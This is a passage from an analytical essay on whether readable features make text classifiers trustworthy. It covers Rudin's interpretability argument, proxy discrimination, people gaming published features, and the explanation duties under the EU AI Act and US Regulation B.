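Rudin reports that a simple set of rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests just as accurately. If someone had to type only two entries, the chance of an error would be 2%, and the defendant could check both.

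Visible features let a judge or auditor notice that something is missing or wrong, let the person affected dispute a particular value, and let the institution give a specific reason. These benefits don't require anyone to trust the model more.

Rudin argues that, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such benefits need not reduce accuracy, although many people assume they do. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that included free-text repair tickets. On a fixed version of the data, the learning methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The large gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing the data. Fixing "not late" in the complaints classifier followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

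Her condition about meaningful features is a serious restriction for text, however, because somebody must turn a message into features before it becomes structured data, and text classifiers lose information at that step. The named features that Wang and colleagues tested were clearly less accurate than opaque embeddings, whereas Suvanto's classifier over words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the best network. Interpretable features can therefore reduce a text classifier's accuracy by a little or a lot, depending on the task and on how many features the designer allows.

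The loss of accuracy also affects people. A readable classifier that is five points less accurate makes 500 more mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. Those affected can contest the mistakes more easily, but many won't try. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that high-stakes decisions need different treatment from tasks such as online advertising, and that designers should aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the opaque one. This is a good aim, but it doesn't help designers choose a model when they can't achieve it.

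Rudin's argument also supports expert.ai less than it may seem to. A neural network that receives features made by rules is still a black box by her definition, because its calculations are too complicated for a person to understand.

### Words that stand in for protected traits

Visible features don't prevent discrimination. Suppose a lender classifies letters from 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 200 belong to a religious minority. The word "temple" occurs in 60 of their letters and in 8 of the other 800. A negative weight on "temple" would lower the scores of 30% of the minority and 1% of everyone else, even though religion is not one of the features.

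An auditor would probably notice "temple". If the designer removed it, training could shift its weight to the name of a district where many of the same applicants live, just as "sick" could take over the weight of "tired". An auditor who doesn't know the city would see only a place name. Rudin makes the same point about criminal justice, where most prediction models use age and criminal history rather than race. Both correlate with race in all the datasets she has worked with. She claims only that an interpretable model makes possible bias easier to detect and debate, which is more defensible than claiming that it makes a model fair.

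To measure the effect of "temple", the lender would have to know which applicants belong to the minority, but European law restricts the use of data on religion. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends its AI Act, widens an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception originally covered providers of high-risk AI systems. According to the regulation's preamble, it now also covers companies that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, when they strictly need the data for this purpose. The wider exception may do more to expose proxies than readable features can alone.

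### Features that people can game

If people know which words affect a classifier's decision, they can change their wording instead of the facts. A customer who wants quick attention could add "late" to every message. In the hotel-review experiment by Arora and colleagues, a list of influential words helped participants reverse many more of BERT's labels. Such a list would equally help someone trying to deceive a classifier.

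Hiding the features offers limited protection, because anyone who can submit many messages and see the verdicts can discover which words matter, even if the classifier is a neural network. Some readable classifiers also resist small edits. The sentence that Suvanto and colleagues examined still counted as machine-written after seven substitutions, because its score came from many small contributions.

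The danger also depends on what the feature measures. A borrower can easily avoid the word "debt", but to lower the ratio of her card balances to her credit limits, she has to repay money, which probably makes her a better credit risk. Features are safer to publish when people can change them only by changing the relevant facts. Text classifiers have few such features, since writers control their own wording. A company can limit this danger by telling each customer the reasons for her own decision without publishing the full list of weights, although customers could still pool what they learn.

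### What European law requires

Expert.ai wrote in 2021 that explainable features would satisfy regulations then still under development. The most important of these was the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Three of its articles are relevant to this claim, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess credit or screen job applicants. They would almost certainly not apply to a classifier that only sorts a shop's complaints.

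Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems after release. This kind of traceability is record-keeping, so a company could comply while using an opaque network as long as it kept adequate logs. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and it does not address whether features should be readable.

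Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Readable features are one way to meet this duty, but the article doesn't require them or rule out post hoc explanations. Providers must also document the system's general logic and the relevance of its parameters, which is about as close as the Act comes to covering features.

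Article 86 gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender with readable features and a linear classifier could easily answer with a list of each feature's contribution. That list may not be a full answer, because the right concerns the whole decision, including what the staff did. An organisation with an opaque model could also try to answer in other ways.

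The 2026 amendment postponed much of this, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Another firm, White & Case, writes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in the Act's third chapter, which contains Articles 12 and 13.

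Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 has not changed, so this right may already apply. Its practical effect is less certain, because it covers only high-risk systems and most of the rules for those systems are not yet in force.

### What American law requires

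The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit is older and more specific. It comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by America's Credit Unions, a trade association, quotes the main requirements. A lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, and can't just tell an applicant that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

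The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains this duty in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. It requires lenders who use a scoring system to name factors that the system actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. In the terms used for features, the reasons must be faithful but don't have to be meaningful.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose a linear classifier gives these contributions:

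| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Existing debt | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 0.4 on residence and 0.7 on debt, so debt is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, she falls short by 0.6 on residence and 0.3 on debt, so residence is the main reason. The lender calculated every contribution exactly and could still give either answer. A traceable classifier lets the lender give a true reason, but doesn't determine which true reason the applicant should hear first.

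In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that these duties also bind lenders who use complex algorithms, and that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complicated to explain. In a second circular, from 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation and its official commentary remain, so lenders still owe applicants specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have the regulator's guidance on how this requirement applies to AI.

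Regulation B is the best legal support for expert.ai's argument because a lender whose model uses unnamed numerical features will find it hard to name the factors that affected a decision. The regulation does not, however, prescribe any kind of feature.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, is voluntary. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including being "explainable and interpretable", safety, security, privacy and fairness. Being valid and reliable is a necessary condition for trustworthiness and the basis for the other characteristics. The framework recommends that organisations explain and document their models but has no requirements for individual features. A company that followed it couldn't claim its AI was trustworthy just because the inputs were readable.

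### A weaker argument that survives

A more careful version of expert.ai's argument would drop the claim that explainable inputs establish trust:

1. People have better grounds for judging a classifier when they can check its reasons as well as its results.
2. They can check its reasons if they can verify each feature value against the text and follow how the values produce the verdict.
3. Readable and valid features make the first of these checks possible. A linear classifier, or a complete table of verdicts for a few features, makes the second possible.
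4. A classifier with both therefore gives people better grounds for deciding whether to trust it.

Unlike expert.ai's article, this version of the argument requires a readable decision step. It also allows for the possibility that the classifier is not trustworthy. A clerk who discovers that the classifier makes errors on messages from bereaved customers, for example, has learned something useful, and she should trust its verdicts on those messages less.
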